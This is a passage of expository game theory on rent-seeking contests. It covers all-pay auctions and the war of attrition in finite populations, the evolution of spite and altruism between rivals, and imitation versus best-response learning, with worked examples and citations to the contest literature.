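If the two applicants are the whole population, their bids range from 0 to 200 hours and average 100, so half of all bids exceed the 100 hours the job is worth. Suppose one applicant, the mutant, always prepares for 150 hours. She gets the job three times in four, which is worth 75 hours to her, so she expects to lose 75. Her rival gets it one time in four and spends 100 hours on average, so he expects to lose 75 too. If she doesn't prepare at all, both expect to break even. Any bid from 0 to 200 gives both applicants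 the same expected payoff, so Ireland's version of the stability test requires only that a mutant earn no more than the others, not that it earn less.

Total spending in an all-pay auction does not depend on n, the number of players in each contest. In a population of ten, it is 111 hours whether the players meet in pairs or in fives, whereas in a Tullock contest with r = 1 the total changes with group size. Ireland shows that the all-pay result holds even if some jobs attract two applicants and others ten, as long as everyone learns from everyone else's results. He also notes that when the common strategy is random, observers may have to watch a mutant bid several times before they can tell that it is bidding differently.

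The same totals apply to some contests that are less decisive than an auction. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed that for every r above 2, a two-player Tullock contest has an equilibrium in which players randomize their effort, and no Nash equilibrium involves overdissipation. According to Ireland, dissipation in these equilibria is complete when players can choose any amount of effort. Selection then raises the total to NV/(N−1) for every r above 2. In a population of ten that meets in pairs, the total rises with r to 111 hours at r = 2 and stays there for higher r.

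Under evolutionary selection, two bidders together spend more than the prize on average. Baye and colleagues found that calculating bidders also overspend in half of all two-player auctions, but not on average. Selection makes overspending in individual auctions more frequent. Ireland's distribution implies that two bidders together exceed the prize in 88% of auctions if they are the whole population, in 72% if the population size N is 4, and in 60% if N = 10. A single auction in which bids exceed the prize is therefore weak evidence about which kind of behaviour produced it. With N = 10, the average total is only 11% of the prize above the Nash level, while totals typically vary by about 45% of the prize from one auction to the next. Telling the two kinds of behaviour apart with any confidence would take roughly 70 auctions.

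### Bids that cannot pay off

An applicant who spends 150 hours preparing for a job that is worth 100 hours of effort to her ends up worse off even if she gets it. Ireland doubted that such behaviour would spread, because a firm that pays more for a contract than it is worth may go bankrupt before anyone copies it, and laws or institutions may stop it from spending that much. He therefore worked out what happens if no bid can exceed V, the value of the prize.

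For two bidders, the stable strategy is then to bid exactly V with probability 2/N, and otherwise to choose evenly between 0 and (N−2)V/(N−1). With V = 100:

| Population (N) | Bids without the limit | Share of bids at exactly 100 | Range of the other bids | Expected total, with or without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 200 | 100% | none | 200 |
| 4 | 0 to 133.3 | 50% | 0 to 66.7 | 133.3 |
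| 10 | 0 to 111.1 | 20% | 0 to 88.9 | 111.1 |
| 100 | 0 to 101.0 | 2% | 0 to 99.0 | 101.0 |

Normally a rival would exploit so many identical bids by bidding slightly more, but the limit prevents this. Bids just below the limit disappear. In a population of four, a bid of 99 hours beats no more rivals than a bid of 67 hours, but a bid of 100 hours has an even chance against everyone else who bids 100.

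The case of an applicant who doesn't prepare shows why the expected total stays the same. In a population of four, she earns zero. Her rival is then certain of the job and earns 100 minus the average bid, while the two players in the other contest each earn 50 minus the average bid. The combined earnings of these three, 200 minus three times the average bid, must be zero in a stable population, because otherwise not preparing would either spread or die out. The average bid is therefore 66.7 hours, with or without the limit. By the same reasoning, with two bidders, a limit saves effort only if it is lower than this average, and then everyone bids the limit.

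Ireland's survival test is weak, as he says, because it allows a bidder to lose money almost every time. His test for firms that compete on output is stricter, since a mutant must not make a loss when it first appears. If selection would otherwise push these firms into losses, they settle at zero profit. Ireland shows that ruling out hopeless bids isn't enough to prevent overdissipation, whereas requiring contestants to break even on average would rule it out by definition.

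### The classic war of attrition

John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to describe animals that settle a dispute by waiting instead of fighting. Suppose two birds display at each other over a territory worth 100 minutes of display to each. When one leaves, both have spent the same number of minutes. A fixed plan fails here too, because if every bird left after 40 minutes, one that stayed for 41 would always win.

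To find the random plan that works, suppose that a rival who is still there will leave during the next short interval dt with probability h·dt. Staying for that interval costs dt and wins V with probability h·dt. If hV is above 1, staying is worth it. If hV is below 1, leaving is better. Birds are willing to leave at different moments only if the two balance all the time, so h = 1/V throughout. A constant rate of leaving means that a bird is still there after t minutes with probability

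e^(−t/V)

which is an exponential distribution with mean V. The minutes already spent make no difference, because the bird has lost them whether it stays or goes. A bird that has displayed for three hours is no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just arrived.

Each bird plans to wait 100 minutes on average, but the contest ends when the less patient one leaves. Each leaves at the rate 1/V, so the first departure comes at the rate 2/V, and the average contest lasts V/2, or 50 minutes. Both birds wait that long, so expected total spending is V and dissipation is complete. Total spending varies a good deal, as in the auction. It exceeds V in about 37% of contests, and in about 14% each bird spends more than the territory is worth.

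Helgesson and Wennberg (2018), in *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*, credit Bishop and Cannings with proving that the exponential strategy is the only ESS. Every waiting time earns zero against this strategy, so its stability depends on whether it earns more against a mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. Two mutants that both wait for m minutes earn V/2 − m each. A bird that uses the exponential strategy earns V(2e^(−m/V) − 1) against such a mutant, which is at least 0.19V more. According to Metzger (2011), in *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, the strategy also passes the stricter stability tests that theorists have since proposed for games with a continuous range of strategies.

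Helgesson and Wennberg also describe a version for several players, which Haigh and Cannings proposed in 1989. The first player to leave takes the smallest prize, the others choose new waiting times, and the process repeats with the next smallest prize. With n players and prizes V₁ to Vₙ in rising order, the stable waiting time in round k is exponential with mean (n−k)(Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ). For example, if three birds compete for territories worth 0, 40 and 100 minutes, their planned waits in round one average 80 minutes. The round lasts 26.7 minutes on average, so the three birds spend 80 minutes in total. In round two, the planned waits average 60 minutes, and the remaining two birds spend an average of 30 minutes each. The average total across both rounds is 140 minutes, equal to the combined value of the territories.

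### The war of attrition in a small population

John Riley reported in 1979 that the exponential strategy is only weakly stable in a finite population. It fares worse under Schaffer's test. If one mutant bird in a population of ten never leaves, it always wins the territory against the common strategy but waits 100 minutes on average, so it earns zero on average. Its rival waits just as long and gets nothing, for an average of −100. The other eight birds still average zero, so the nine birds that use the common strategy average −11.1, which is less than the mutant earns.

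The derivation below applies Schaffer's test directly and does not come from a published paper. Suppose that the N players meet in random pairs. Let p be the mutant's chance of winning and c the expected time cost, which is the same for both contestants. The mutant earns pV − c and its rival earns (1 − p)V − c. Subtracting the average payoff of the other N − 1 players gives

pV − c − ((1 − p)V − c)/(N−1) + a constant

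or, after rearranging,

p × NV/(N−1) − c × (N−2)/(N−1) + a constant.

The weight on winning is the same as in the all-pay auction, but the weight on cost has fallen below 1, because every minute the mutant holds out costs its rival a minute as well. Dividing by (N−2)/(N−1) turns this into the objective of an ordinary war of attrition over a prize of NV/(N−2). The stable strategy, if there is one, is therefore an exponential waiting time with mean NV/(N−2), and the expected total cost is also NV/(N−2). For a prize of 100:

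| Population (N) | All-pay auction, expected total | War of attrition, expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | no finite solution |
| 4 | 133.3 | 200 |
| 10 | 111.1 | 125 |
| 100 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| Very large | 100 | 100 |

The excess over the prize is 2V/(N−2), more than twice the excess in the auction. If the two birds are the whole population, neither can fall behind by waiting, since its rival loses just as much, and the bird that leaves first always ends up worse off than the other. Something outside the contest then has to end it. If that is nightfall, both birds will display until then, and the amount they lose depends on the length of the day, not on the value of the territory.

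Ireland's weight ρ on the rival inside the contest can also replace the population size in the war of attrition. Total spending becomes V(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3V if contestants give their rival a weight of one half and 19V if they give it nine tenths. In an auction between two bidders, total spending is V(1 + ρ), which never exceeds 2V. The weight contestants give their rival's results therefore affects spending much more in wars of attrition than in auctions.

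How stable the strategy is depends on the mutants. A lone mutant ties with the other players whatever waiting time it chooses, so it can drift in but has no advantage. Two or more mutants that share the same alternative strategy fall behind. In that comparison the value of the prize cancels out, and the mutants' deficit is proportional to

∫(G(t) − F(t))² dt

where F and G are the waiting-time distributions of the common strategy and the mutant one. This is positive whenever the two differ. The reason is that contests between birds with the same strategy last longer, on average, than contests between birds with different ones, and a second mutant gives the first someone of its own kind to waste time on.

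Two different mutants can both succeed when they appear together. Suppose that in a population of ten birds, one never leaves and another leaves at once. Averaged over all possible pairings, the eight birds with the common strategy earn −12.5 each. The bird that never leaves earns −11.1, because it sometimes wins easily against the one that leaves at once. The bird that leaves at once does best, earning zero, because it avoids the losses that the bird that never leaves inflicts on the others. Schaffer found something similar in a simpler game with two players and two possible moves: a random ESS withstands any one type of mutant, but withstanding two types at once requires a separate condition. The strategy holds if mutants are rare enough to appear one type at a time, but may not hold otherwise.

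### Why Leininger's formula gives a lower figure

Leininger gives a different answer in his 2019 paper. He treats the war of attrition as a second-price all-pay auction, in which the losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the highest losing bid. He then replaces V with the transfer value nV/(n−1) in the known Nash solution. For two players who make up the whole population, this gives an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 2V and a total cost of 2V, whereas the derivation above has no finite solution.

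Suppose birds compete for a territory worth 100 minutes of waiting, and each waits 200 minutes on average before giving up. This strategy is not stable, because a mutant that never leaves does better than its rival. The mutant always wins, but it waits 200 minutes on average and so has an average net loss of 100 minutes. Its rival waits just as long and gets nothing, so it loses 200 minutes on average and the mutant gets ahead.

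The error comes from assuming that a player cannot change what rivals spend, as Leininger does when he shows that trying to beat the average is the same as playing a transfer contest. The assumption holds in Tullock contests and ordinary all-pay auctions, where everyone pays exactly what they chose to spend. In a second-price auction, the highest losing bid determines what the winner pays, so a player who bids more can make a rival pay more even while losing. The transfer value includes the prize that rivals miss out on but not this extra payment. Leininger's conclusion that spending under selection never exceeds the transfer value therefore doesn't extend to wars of attrition. In a population of four that meets in pairs, total spending under selection is 200, but it would be 133.3 if a player's waiting did not affect what its rival paid.

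### When nobody knows what the prize is worth to a rival

In the classic model, a contestant gains nothing on average and would do just as well by not competing. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this result "rather unsatisfactory" and point out that it no longer holds if contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation. For example, a hungry bird may value a territory more than a well-fed one, and its rival may not be able to tell how hungry it is.

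In the symmetric equilibrium, a bird no longer chooses at random. It waits for a fixed time that depends on its valuation. As before, a bird with valuation v should stay while its rival is leaving at a rate above 1/v. Birds with low valuations leave early, so the longer a rival has stayed, the more it probably values the territory and the less likely it is to leave in the next minute. Each bird leaves when that rate has fallen to 1/v. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the waiting time is

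T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v)

Suppose birds value a territory at between 0 and 100 minutes of waiting. A bird that values it at 20 will wait up to about 2 minutes, one that values it at 50 up to 19 minutes, and one that values it at 90 up to 140 minutes. The bird that values the territory more always wins.

The two birds together spend 33.3 minutes on average, and the territory is worth 66.7 to the average winner, so dissipation is 50%. Expected total spending in this equilibrium equals the loser's average valuation. Private information reduces the waste in proportion to how much contestants' valuations differ. If valuations range only from 90 to 110, the birds together spend 96.7 minutes on average, the territory is worth 103.3 to the average winner, and dissipation is back up to 94%.

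It also offers an explanation for the random waiting times in the classic model. Metzger cites a proof by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber that as the range of valuations shrinks to a single value, the distribution of waiting times approaches the exponential distribution. Tiny differences in hunger that a rival cannot see would therefore produce the same pattern, even if the birds did not randomise.

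In an all-pay auction with these valuations, expected total spending is also 33.3, but the bids are much less extreme. A bidder who values the prize at 90 spends 40.5, and nobody spends more than 50. Amann and Leininger (1996) showed that a two-player all-pay auction with private valuations has only one equilibrium. The war of attrition has many, including some close to the extreme where one side yields at once.

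A small population raises spending here as well. If each bird's valuation changes from one contest to the next, every waiting time is multiplied by N/(N−2), by the same argument as in the classic game. This extension doesn't come from a published paper either. With valuations between 0 and 100, the expected total rises from 33.3 to 41.7 minutes in a population of ten and to 66.7 in a population of four. The total reaches what the territory is worth to the average winner only in the population of four. With a single known valuation, the expected total in a population of four would be twice the value of the territory.

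It is less certain that selection would keep a population at the private-information equilibrium. In 1978 Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith found the equilibrium to be evolutionarily stable, and Metzger agrees that any other waiting time does worse against it. But he also considers what happens if the whole population shifts slightly away from the equilibrium at once. The arrival of a small group of newcomers with different valuations can cause this. It changes the equilibrium waiting times for everyone, so the birds already there are all slightly off equilibrium even though none of them has changed its behaviour. Metzger proves that there is always some nearby strategy such that, once most of the population plays it, birds with certain valuations do worse by returning to the equilibrium. Under a common condition on how valuations are distributed, no such strategy has this effect at every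 valuation, so any breakdown would be partial.

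## How envy, spite and altruism toward rivals evolve

In the models so far, selection acts directly on effort. An applicant copies or inherits a number of hours and prepares for that long, whoever the rival is. But people usually decide how long to prepare based on what they want. Someone who only wants the job will stop sooner than someone who would also hate to lose it to a former classmate. Selection may therefore act on what people want, with each person then calculating how long to prepare.

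Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, traces it to Robert Frank and to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. Players inherit preferences, which may include feelings about a rival. When two players meet, their efforts form a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. Their material payoffs, what they win minus what they spend, then determine which preferences become more common. An envious applicant may be miserable when her rival gets the job, but her misery affects whether envy spreads only by changing how long she prepares.

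### Wanting to come out ahead

Leininger analyses a Tullock contest with r = 1 between a selfish player and a player who maximises relative payoff. Suppose again that the prize is a job worth 100 hours. The relative-payoff maximiser counts the selfish applicant's loss as his gain, so he acts as if the job were worth 200 hours. In equilibrium he therefore prepares for twice as long as the selfish applicant.

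| Pairing | Effort | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | V/4 each (25 hours) | V/4 each (25) |
| Selfish player | 2V/9 (22.2) | V/9 (11.1) |
| Her relative-payoff rival | 4V/9 (44.4) | 2V/9 (22.2) |
| Two relative-payoff maximisers | V/2 each (50) | 0 each |

Of the two applicants, only the selfish one is trying to maximise her own payoff, yet she earns half as much as the other. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) shows that the same thing happens in many other games, including arms races. The argument is simplest for two-player games in which more effort by one player makes more effort worthwhile for the other. If the selfish player were ahead in equilibrium, the other could copy her action and improve both his own payoff and his position relative to her, so it could not have been an equilibrium. Tullock contests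 don't meet the condition on effort, because extra effort encourages a rival who is spending more and discourages one who is spending less, but the selfish player still earns less in Leininger's example.

As before, whether his preference spreads depends on the size of the population, because he earns 22.2 but two selfish applicants who meet each other earn 25 each. The other applicants average 20.4 in a population of four, so his preference spreads, and 23.5 in a population of ten, so it declines. In a population of six, they average the same as he earns.

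### How much spite survives

Leininger lets preferences vary continuously. A player maximises its own payoff minus α times its rival's payoff, so α = 0 is pure selfishness and α = 1 is the wish to come out ahead. A negative α is altruism. The rival's spending is outside its control, so it acts as if the prize were (1 + α)V. When a player with weight α₁ meets one with weight α₂, its material payoff is

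F(α₁, α₂) = V(1 + α₁)(1 − α₁α₂)/(2 + α₁ + α₂)²

Against a selfish rival this becomes V(1 + α₁)/(2 + α₁)², which is highest at α₁ = 0. Selfishness is therefore stable in an infinite population, and Leininger proves that no other preference is.

In a population of N, Schaffer's test requires the stable preference to maximise

F(α₁, α₂) − F(α₂, α₁)/(N−1)

when everyone else has it too. Setting the derivative with respect to α₁ to zero, and then setting both weights equal to α, gives

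α = 1/(N−1)

This is also the weight that the rival's payoff gets when selection depends on the mutant's payoff relative to everyone else's. Players with the surviving preference therefore try to maximize what selection rewards. Each player's effort is (1 + α)V/4, or NV/(4(N−1)), the same effort that direct selection on effort produces in two-player contests with r = 1. Leininger proves that the two efforts are equal for every population size.

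| Population (N) | Stable α | Effort each | Material payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| Very large | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If both players have the same α, each earns (1 − α)V/4, so both would gain from being less spiteful. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) prove that this holds even when the players' costs differ or when lobbyists are unsure which of two politicians has the power to decide. But when firms compete on output, a little mutual altruism can lower both firms' profits. Milchtaich and Zahojay assume both players share the same attitude, as when two companies own stock in each other, and do not ask how it would evolve. Selection would quickly undermine shared altruism in a large population, because two altruists with α = −½ earn 37.5 hours each, while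 a selfish player who meets one of them earns 44.4.

### Wanting the prize too much

An applicant who is indifferent to her rival but overestimates the value of the job will prepare for longer, just as a spiteful applicant does. Boudreau and Shunda (2012), in *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, find that selection in finite populations favours this mistake, and that the resulting effort again matches the effort that evolves when selection acts on effort directly. In a two-player contest, the perceived prize therefore has to be NV/(N−1), where N is the population size and V is the prize's true value. In a population of four, applicants would believe that a job worth 100 hours was worth 133.

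An observer who saw only how many hours an applicant spent preparing could not tell whether she was spiteful or overvalued the job. If she competed against a random device, she would still prepare too long if she overvalued the job, but not if she were merely spiteful, because she would have nobody to harm. Other kinds of overoptimism don't have the same effect. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that in a contest between two equally able players, the one who more strongly overestimates the effect of his own effort spends less than his rival, and greater overconfidence in either player lowers the effort of both.

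The outcome also depends on what determines a type's growth rate. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, lets types with different degrees of spite compete in three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. He reports that selection eliminates spite in one version, drives it to its maximum in another and preserves a range of degrees in the third. But Karev subtracts a share of the rival's payoff from a type's growth rate, whereas Leininger subtracts it only from what the player wants. In the version that favours maximum spite, two defectors lose 2 each. Subtracting a rival's negative payoff adds to a type's growth, so spiteful types grow faster because everyone is doing badly. Karev's equations also imply that the range in the third version should eventually disappear. Once nearly everyone defects,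 a type with degree of spite β grows at the rate 1 − β, so the least spiteful type wins. These examples therefore provide little evidence about contests in which only material payoffs affect growth.

### Why altruists and envious players can coexist

The best reply to a very spiteful rival is some altruism. Against a relative-payoff maximiser, a selfish applicant earns 11.1 hours, while Leininger's formulas imply that a somewhat altruistic one (α = −⅓) would earn 12.5. She prepares for only 12.5 hours, and her rival, who no longer has to work as hard to stay ahead, cuts his preparation from 44.4 hours to 37.5. He gains much more than she does, and his payoff rises to 37.5 hours.

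Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, shows that a mixture of altruists and envious players can be stable in an all-pay auction. Players meet at random in a very large population and don't know which type they are facing. An altruist gets some pleasure from a rival's success and acts as if a prize worth V were worth only (1 − a)V. An envious player suffers from that success and acts as if the prize were worth (1 + b)V. Because envious players care more about winning, they always bid more than altruists.

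If a share g of the population is altruistic, the material payoffs are

- gaV/2 for an altruist, and
- gaV − (1 − g)bV/2 for an envious player.

The two are equal when g = b/(a + b). If a and b are both ½, the stable population is half altruists. For a job worth 100 hours, altruists then prepare for between 0 and 25 hours, and envious applicants for between 25 and 100. Altruists win a quarter of the time and spend 12.5 hours on average, while envious applicants win three quarters of the time and spend 62.5. Both gain 12.5 hours on average, whereas selfish players in an all-pay auction gain nothing.

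Each type earns more than the other when it is in the minority, so the share of altruists returns to a half. If altruists rise to 80% of the population, they earn 20 hours each, but the envious earn 35 because they mostly meet altruists, who are easy to beat. If altruists fall to 20%, they still earn 5 hours, while the envious mostly meet each other and lose 10. Konrad calls the relationship a symbiosis, although all of the surplus comes from the altruists' restraint, and nobody would gain anything if a were zero. The formula for g also implies that stronger envy raises the share of altruists, because envious players who bid more do worse against each other.

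Schmidt (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of altruism and envy in Tullock contests*, takes up the same two attitudes in Tullock contests. Milchtaich and Zahojay refer to Schmidt as a precedent for their finding that altruism raises payoffs there and spite lowers them. Leininger's payoff formula shows how the mixture would fare if players knew each other's type. For r = 1, with altruists at α = −½ and envious players at α = ½, the payoffs are:

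| | Against an altruist | Against an envious player |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an altruist | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Payoff to an envious player | 46.9 | 12.5 |

As in the hawk–dove game, each type does better when it is rare. The population settles at one quarter altruists, with everybody earning 21.1. Selfish players earn 25 in this contest, so the mixture leaves its members worse off than a selfish population, whereas in Konrad's auction it makes them better off.

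The mixture is stable only while nobody is selfish, because, as Konrad shows, a selfish player can invade any combination of altruists and envious players. In the auction example, a selfish applicant would prepare for 25 hours, just enough to beat every altruist, and would not try to beat the envious applicants, who prepare for longer. She would earn 25 hours on average, twice as much as an altruist or an envious applicant. Selfish players then take over, and once everyone is selfish, they all earn nothing.

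### What changes when rivals can see preferences

A common objection to indirect evolution is that preferences can affect a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows about them. An applicant who secretly hates losing prepares for longer, but his rivals don't prepare less in response. The objection is correct about the relative-payoff maximiser in Leininger's example. If his selfish rival doesn't know his preference and sticks to 25 hours, he prepares for 45.7 hours and earns 18.9, compared with 22.2 if the rival knows. When his preference is hidden, it spreads only in a population of two or three, rather than up to five.

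Alger illustrates the point with two people who fish in the same lake, where one person's catch leaves less for the other. When both maximise their own catch net of effort, each makes an effort of 4 and earns 16. A spiteful newcomer, who puts a weight of ½ on harming the other, raises her effort to 4.52. The other person sees that she is spiteful and cuts his effort to 3.87, so she earns 16.02. If he could not tell and stayed at 4, she would choose an effort of 4.5 and earn only 15.75. Spite therefore spreads here even in an infinite population, but only if others can see it. Alger cites a more general theorem by Heifetz and colleagues, which shows that in a broad class of games where players can observe each other's preferences, some other preference can invade a population of people who maximise their own payoffs.

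The two-player Tullock contest is an exception. When both players spend the same amount, a small increase by one leaves the other's best effort unchanged. A slightly spiteful player therefore gains nothing from having its preferences observed, which is why selfishness survives in Leininger's infinite population. For the same reason, the objection does not overturn his finite-population result. If preferences are hidden, only the mutant's own effort changes, so Schaffer's test applies directly to effort, and the stable α is still 1/(N−1).

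With three players, it starts to matter whether rivals can see a player's preferences. The following calculation extends Leininger's approach but is not from his paper. Three selfish applicants prepare for 22.2 hours each and earn 11.1. Suppose the others know that one applicant wants the job as if it were worth 150 hours. She prepares for 37.5 hours, the other two cut back to 18.75, and she earns 12.5. Her preference would spread even in a population of a million. If the others could not see it and stayed at 22.2, she would earn 8.4 and her preference would die out.

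In a very large population with visible preferences, n players end up spending a total of

V(n−1)²/((n−1)² + 1)

For a job worth 100 hours, three applicants who can see each other's preferences spend 80 hours in total and five spend 94, compared with 67 and 80 if preferences are hidden. The total never reaches the job's value. But if the three applicants are the whole population, they spend 100 hours whether or not they can see each other's preferences. At that total, small changes in anyone's effort no longer affect the mutant's relative payoff, so it gains nothing from making the others reduce their effort.

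In all-pay auctions, Konrad's conclusion about selfish players reverses if rivals can recognise each other's preferences. Both envy and altruism can then invade a selfish population, whereas selfish players take over if preferences are hidden. Selfish applicants who meet each other earn nothing on average. When a selfish applicant meets a known envious one (b = ½), she gives up without preparing a third of the time, and the envious applicant earns an average of 16.7 hours. When she meets a known altruist (a = ½), she never needs to prepare for more than 50 hours. The altruist prepares for 12.5 hours on average, wins a quarter of the time and earns an average of 12.5 hours.

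Preferences are easier to observe in some contests than in others. Leininger suggests that players may reach their equilibrium efforts by learning, in which case a rival only has to know how hard someone usually competes, not why. Rivals who meet repeatedly can learn this, but strangers in a large population have little chance to. Companies can also reveal their aims deliberately. Koçkesen and colleagues describe owners who choose their managers' objectives before the managers compete, and find that in some markets owners do best by rewarding profit relative to other firms. This works as a commitment only if the other firms know about it.

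### When like meets like

Altruism can evolve even when others cannot see it, if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. Konrad describes Bergstrom's argument that an egoist may do better than an altruistic brother or sister, but egoists have egoistic children who grow up with each other, while the children of altruists grow up among altruists.

Its effect on a contest is easy to calculate. Let σ be a mutant's chance of meeting another mutant of the same kind, minus an ordinary player's chance of meeting a mutant. For two players and r = 1, comparing the payoffs of mutants and ordinary players gives a stable effort of

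(1 − σ)V/4

which is how hard players would compete if they had an α of −σ. If σ is ¼, two applicants prepare for 18.75 hours each and earn 31.25, compared with 25 for selfish applicants. They don't have to recognise each other or know why they hold back.

The same formula covers spite in small populations. A lone mutant among N players never meets another mutant, while each of the others meets it with probability 1/(N−1). So σ is −1/(N−1), and α is 1/(N−1), as Leininger found. Spite disappears when mutants meet each other as often as everyone else meets them, and altruism evolves when they meet each other more often. For example, suppose a population of ten meets in pairs and includes two mutants with the same preference. Under random matching, the mutants would face each other one time in nine, and each of the other eight players would face a mutant two times in nine. If the mutants are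 sisters who compete with each other one time in three, the others meet a mutant only one time in six. Then σ is +⅙, and the stable effort falls from 27.8 hours under random matching to 20.8.

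## Learning rules and where they lead

An applicant who misses out on a job can learn from it in two ways. She can find out who did best and prepare as he did, which depends on other people's payoffs, or she can work out how long she should have prepared given what the others did, which depends only on her own. In small contests, these two ways of learning can lead to very different amounts of wasted effort.

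### Copying the highest earner

Suppose the two applicants compete every month for a job worth 100 hours, with r = 1. After each round, both adopt the effort of whoever earned more. If both start at the Nash effort of 25 hours, they earn the same and nothing changes. But now and then one of them tries something else, out of curiosity or by mistake:

| Both prepare for | One tries | Her payoff | His payoff | Both then choose |
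|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 30 |
| 30 | 45 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 45 |
| 45 | 40 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 45 |
| 45 | 50 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | −5.5 | −4.5 | 50 |

Each increase looks like a success, but by the end they both earn nothing.

Applicants experiment with both higher and lower effort, but effort stays high because reaching 50 takes one experiment and leaving it takes two. From any other common effort, an applicant who happens to try 50 comes out ahead, and the other copies her. At 50, an applicant who tries something else alone falls behind, so they leave 50 only if both experiment in the same round. If each experiments once in 100 rounds, both do so together once in 10,000. As experiments become rarer, the share of time spent at 50 approaches 100%. Economists call such an outcome stochastically stable.

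Fernando Vega-Redondo made this argument in 1997 for firms that choose how much to produce. When the price is above cost, a firm that expands lowers everyone's profit but earns more than its competitors, because it sells more at the same price. When the price is below cost, a firm that cuts back loses less than the others. Copying therefore drives the price to cost, as in Ireland's two-firm example. Sano applied the method to Tullock contests and found that the stochastically stable effort is rV/n, the same result as Schaffer's test.

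In his 2006 working paper, Sano claims that this holds for r up to n, far beyond the limit of n/(n−1) for the ESS. Five applicants with r = 2 would then prepare for 40 hours each, which adds up to twice the value of the job. This extension looks doubtful. At 40 hours, each applicant expects to lose 20 hours' worth. If one of them stops preparing, she earns zero while the other four expect to lose 15, so they may all copy her. The next applicant who prepares for even an hour is then certain of the job, and effort starts to rise again. Sano's proof rules out certain direct moves from one common effort level to another, but it doesn't cover this route through zero effort. Below n/(n−1) the problem doesn't arise, because an applicant who quits earns less than the others.

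Sano also assumes that each player gets a share of the prize, instead of one winner being drawn, and this assumption matters more in practice. If there is only one job and applicants judge by a single round, they will usually copy whoever got it. When applicants each put in 50 hours, one who tries 60 gets the job 55% of the time, and one who tries 40 gets it 44% of the time. Increases therefore spread more often than cuts, and effort gradually rises above 50 hours. Applicants avoid this if they average their results over many rounds before copying anyone.

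### Refusing to copy a loss

Because he doubts that anyone would copy a player who made a loss, Sano also analysed a modified rule in which players copy the highest earner only if that player at least broke even. If nobody broke even, the players who reconsider their effort spend nothing in the next round.

For r up to 1, this makes no difference. For larger r, Sano finds two stochastically stable outcomes. In one, everyone spends V/n, so total spending equals the prize, and in the other, nobody spends anything.

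At r = 1.2, for example, the original rule leads two applicants to prepare for 60 hours each. Under the modified rule, they can reach 50 hours each, where both break even. If one then tries 55, that applicant expects to lose 2.1 hours and the other 2.9, so neither result is worth copying. If only one gives up, the other gets the job and the quitter copies that effort. If both give up at once, neither prepares until one tries again and gets the job unopposed.

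Sano concludes that full dissipation "may prevail in the long run" when returns to effort increase. His upper limit is sound, since no common effort above V/n can last under this rule, but spending may not stay near that limit. The first applicant to try again after a collapse might prepare for only 10 hours and gain 90. Both then stay at 10 until someone experiments again, which takes about as long as it does at 50. By this reasoning, which is not Sano's, every common effort from zero to V/n is stochastically stable, and average spending depends on which experiments people try.

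Sano expects players to experiment more when nobody is competing, because there is nobody to copy and the prize is unclaimed. A large entry fee could reverse this and leave the prize uncontested. He also cites a result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that a modeller can obtain any long-run prediction by choosing how the rate of experiments varies. When rivals hide their spending, as with bribes, players can learn only from their own experience, which Sano thinks could lead to a quite different outcome.

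### Working out the best reply

In best-response learning, players take turns to choose the effort that maximises their own payoff against their rivals' latest efforts. With r = 1, the best reply to rivals who spend s in total is

√(sV) − s

or nothing if s is above V. Suppose the two applicants start at 50 hours each, where copying left them. The first cuts back to 20.7 hours, the second replies with 24.8, and the first then returns to almost exactly 25. Three moves are enough to undo the overspending, because neither applicant gains anything from the other's loss.

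In *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) prove that when r = 1, two identical players always converge to equilibrium so fast that, once they are close, each move roughly doubles the number of correct decimal places. With three or more players, convergence is slower and depends on the order of moves. If a randomly chosen player moves each time, the number of moves needed grows slightly faster than the number of players.

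Ghosh and Goldberg build on a result from 2017 by Christian Ewerhart, who showed that identical players in these contests all act as if they were minimising the same function. For a prize of 1 and total effort S, that function is

S³/3 − (the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of players)

plus a constant. Its slope in xᵢ is S² minus the rivals' total effort, which is zero exactly when player i is making its best reply. Since every such reply lowers the function, the players cannot go round in circles.

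*Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the result to contests in which each extra hour costs at least as much as the one before. These include every Tullock contest with r up to 1. Identical players converge whatever order they move in, as long as nobody stops moving for good. The theorems don't cover r above 1, where copying can lead to overdissipation.

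Players with unequal costs may never settle on steady levels of effort. In one of Ghosh and Goldberg's examples, effort costs one player only 0.16 times as much as it costs the other. Scaled to the job example, both applicants start at 25 hours, and the one who finds preparation easier replies with 100. Her rival drops out, she cuts back to 25, he returns with 25, and the cycle repeats. Her choice of 25 is an assumption, because any positive effort beats a rival who does nothing, so a smaller one is always better and no best reply exists. But similar cycles exist in which she cuts back to much less than 25, and Ghosh found one in which no player ever has to reply to zero effort. Ghosh and Goldberg's simulations converged when the cost difference was smaller than in this example.

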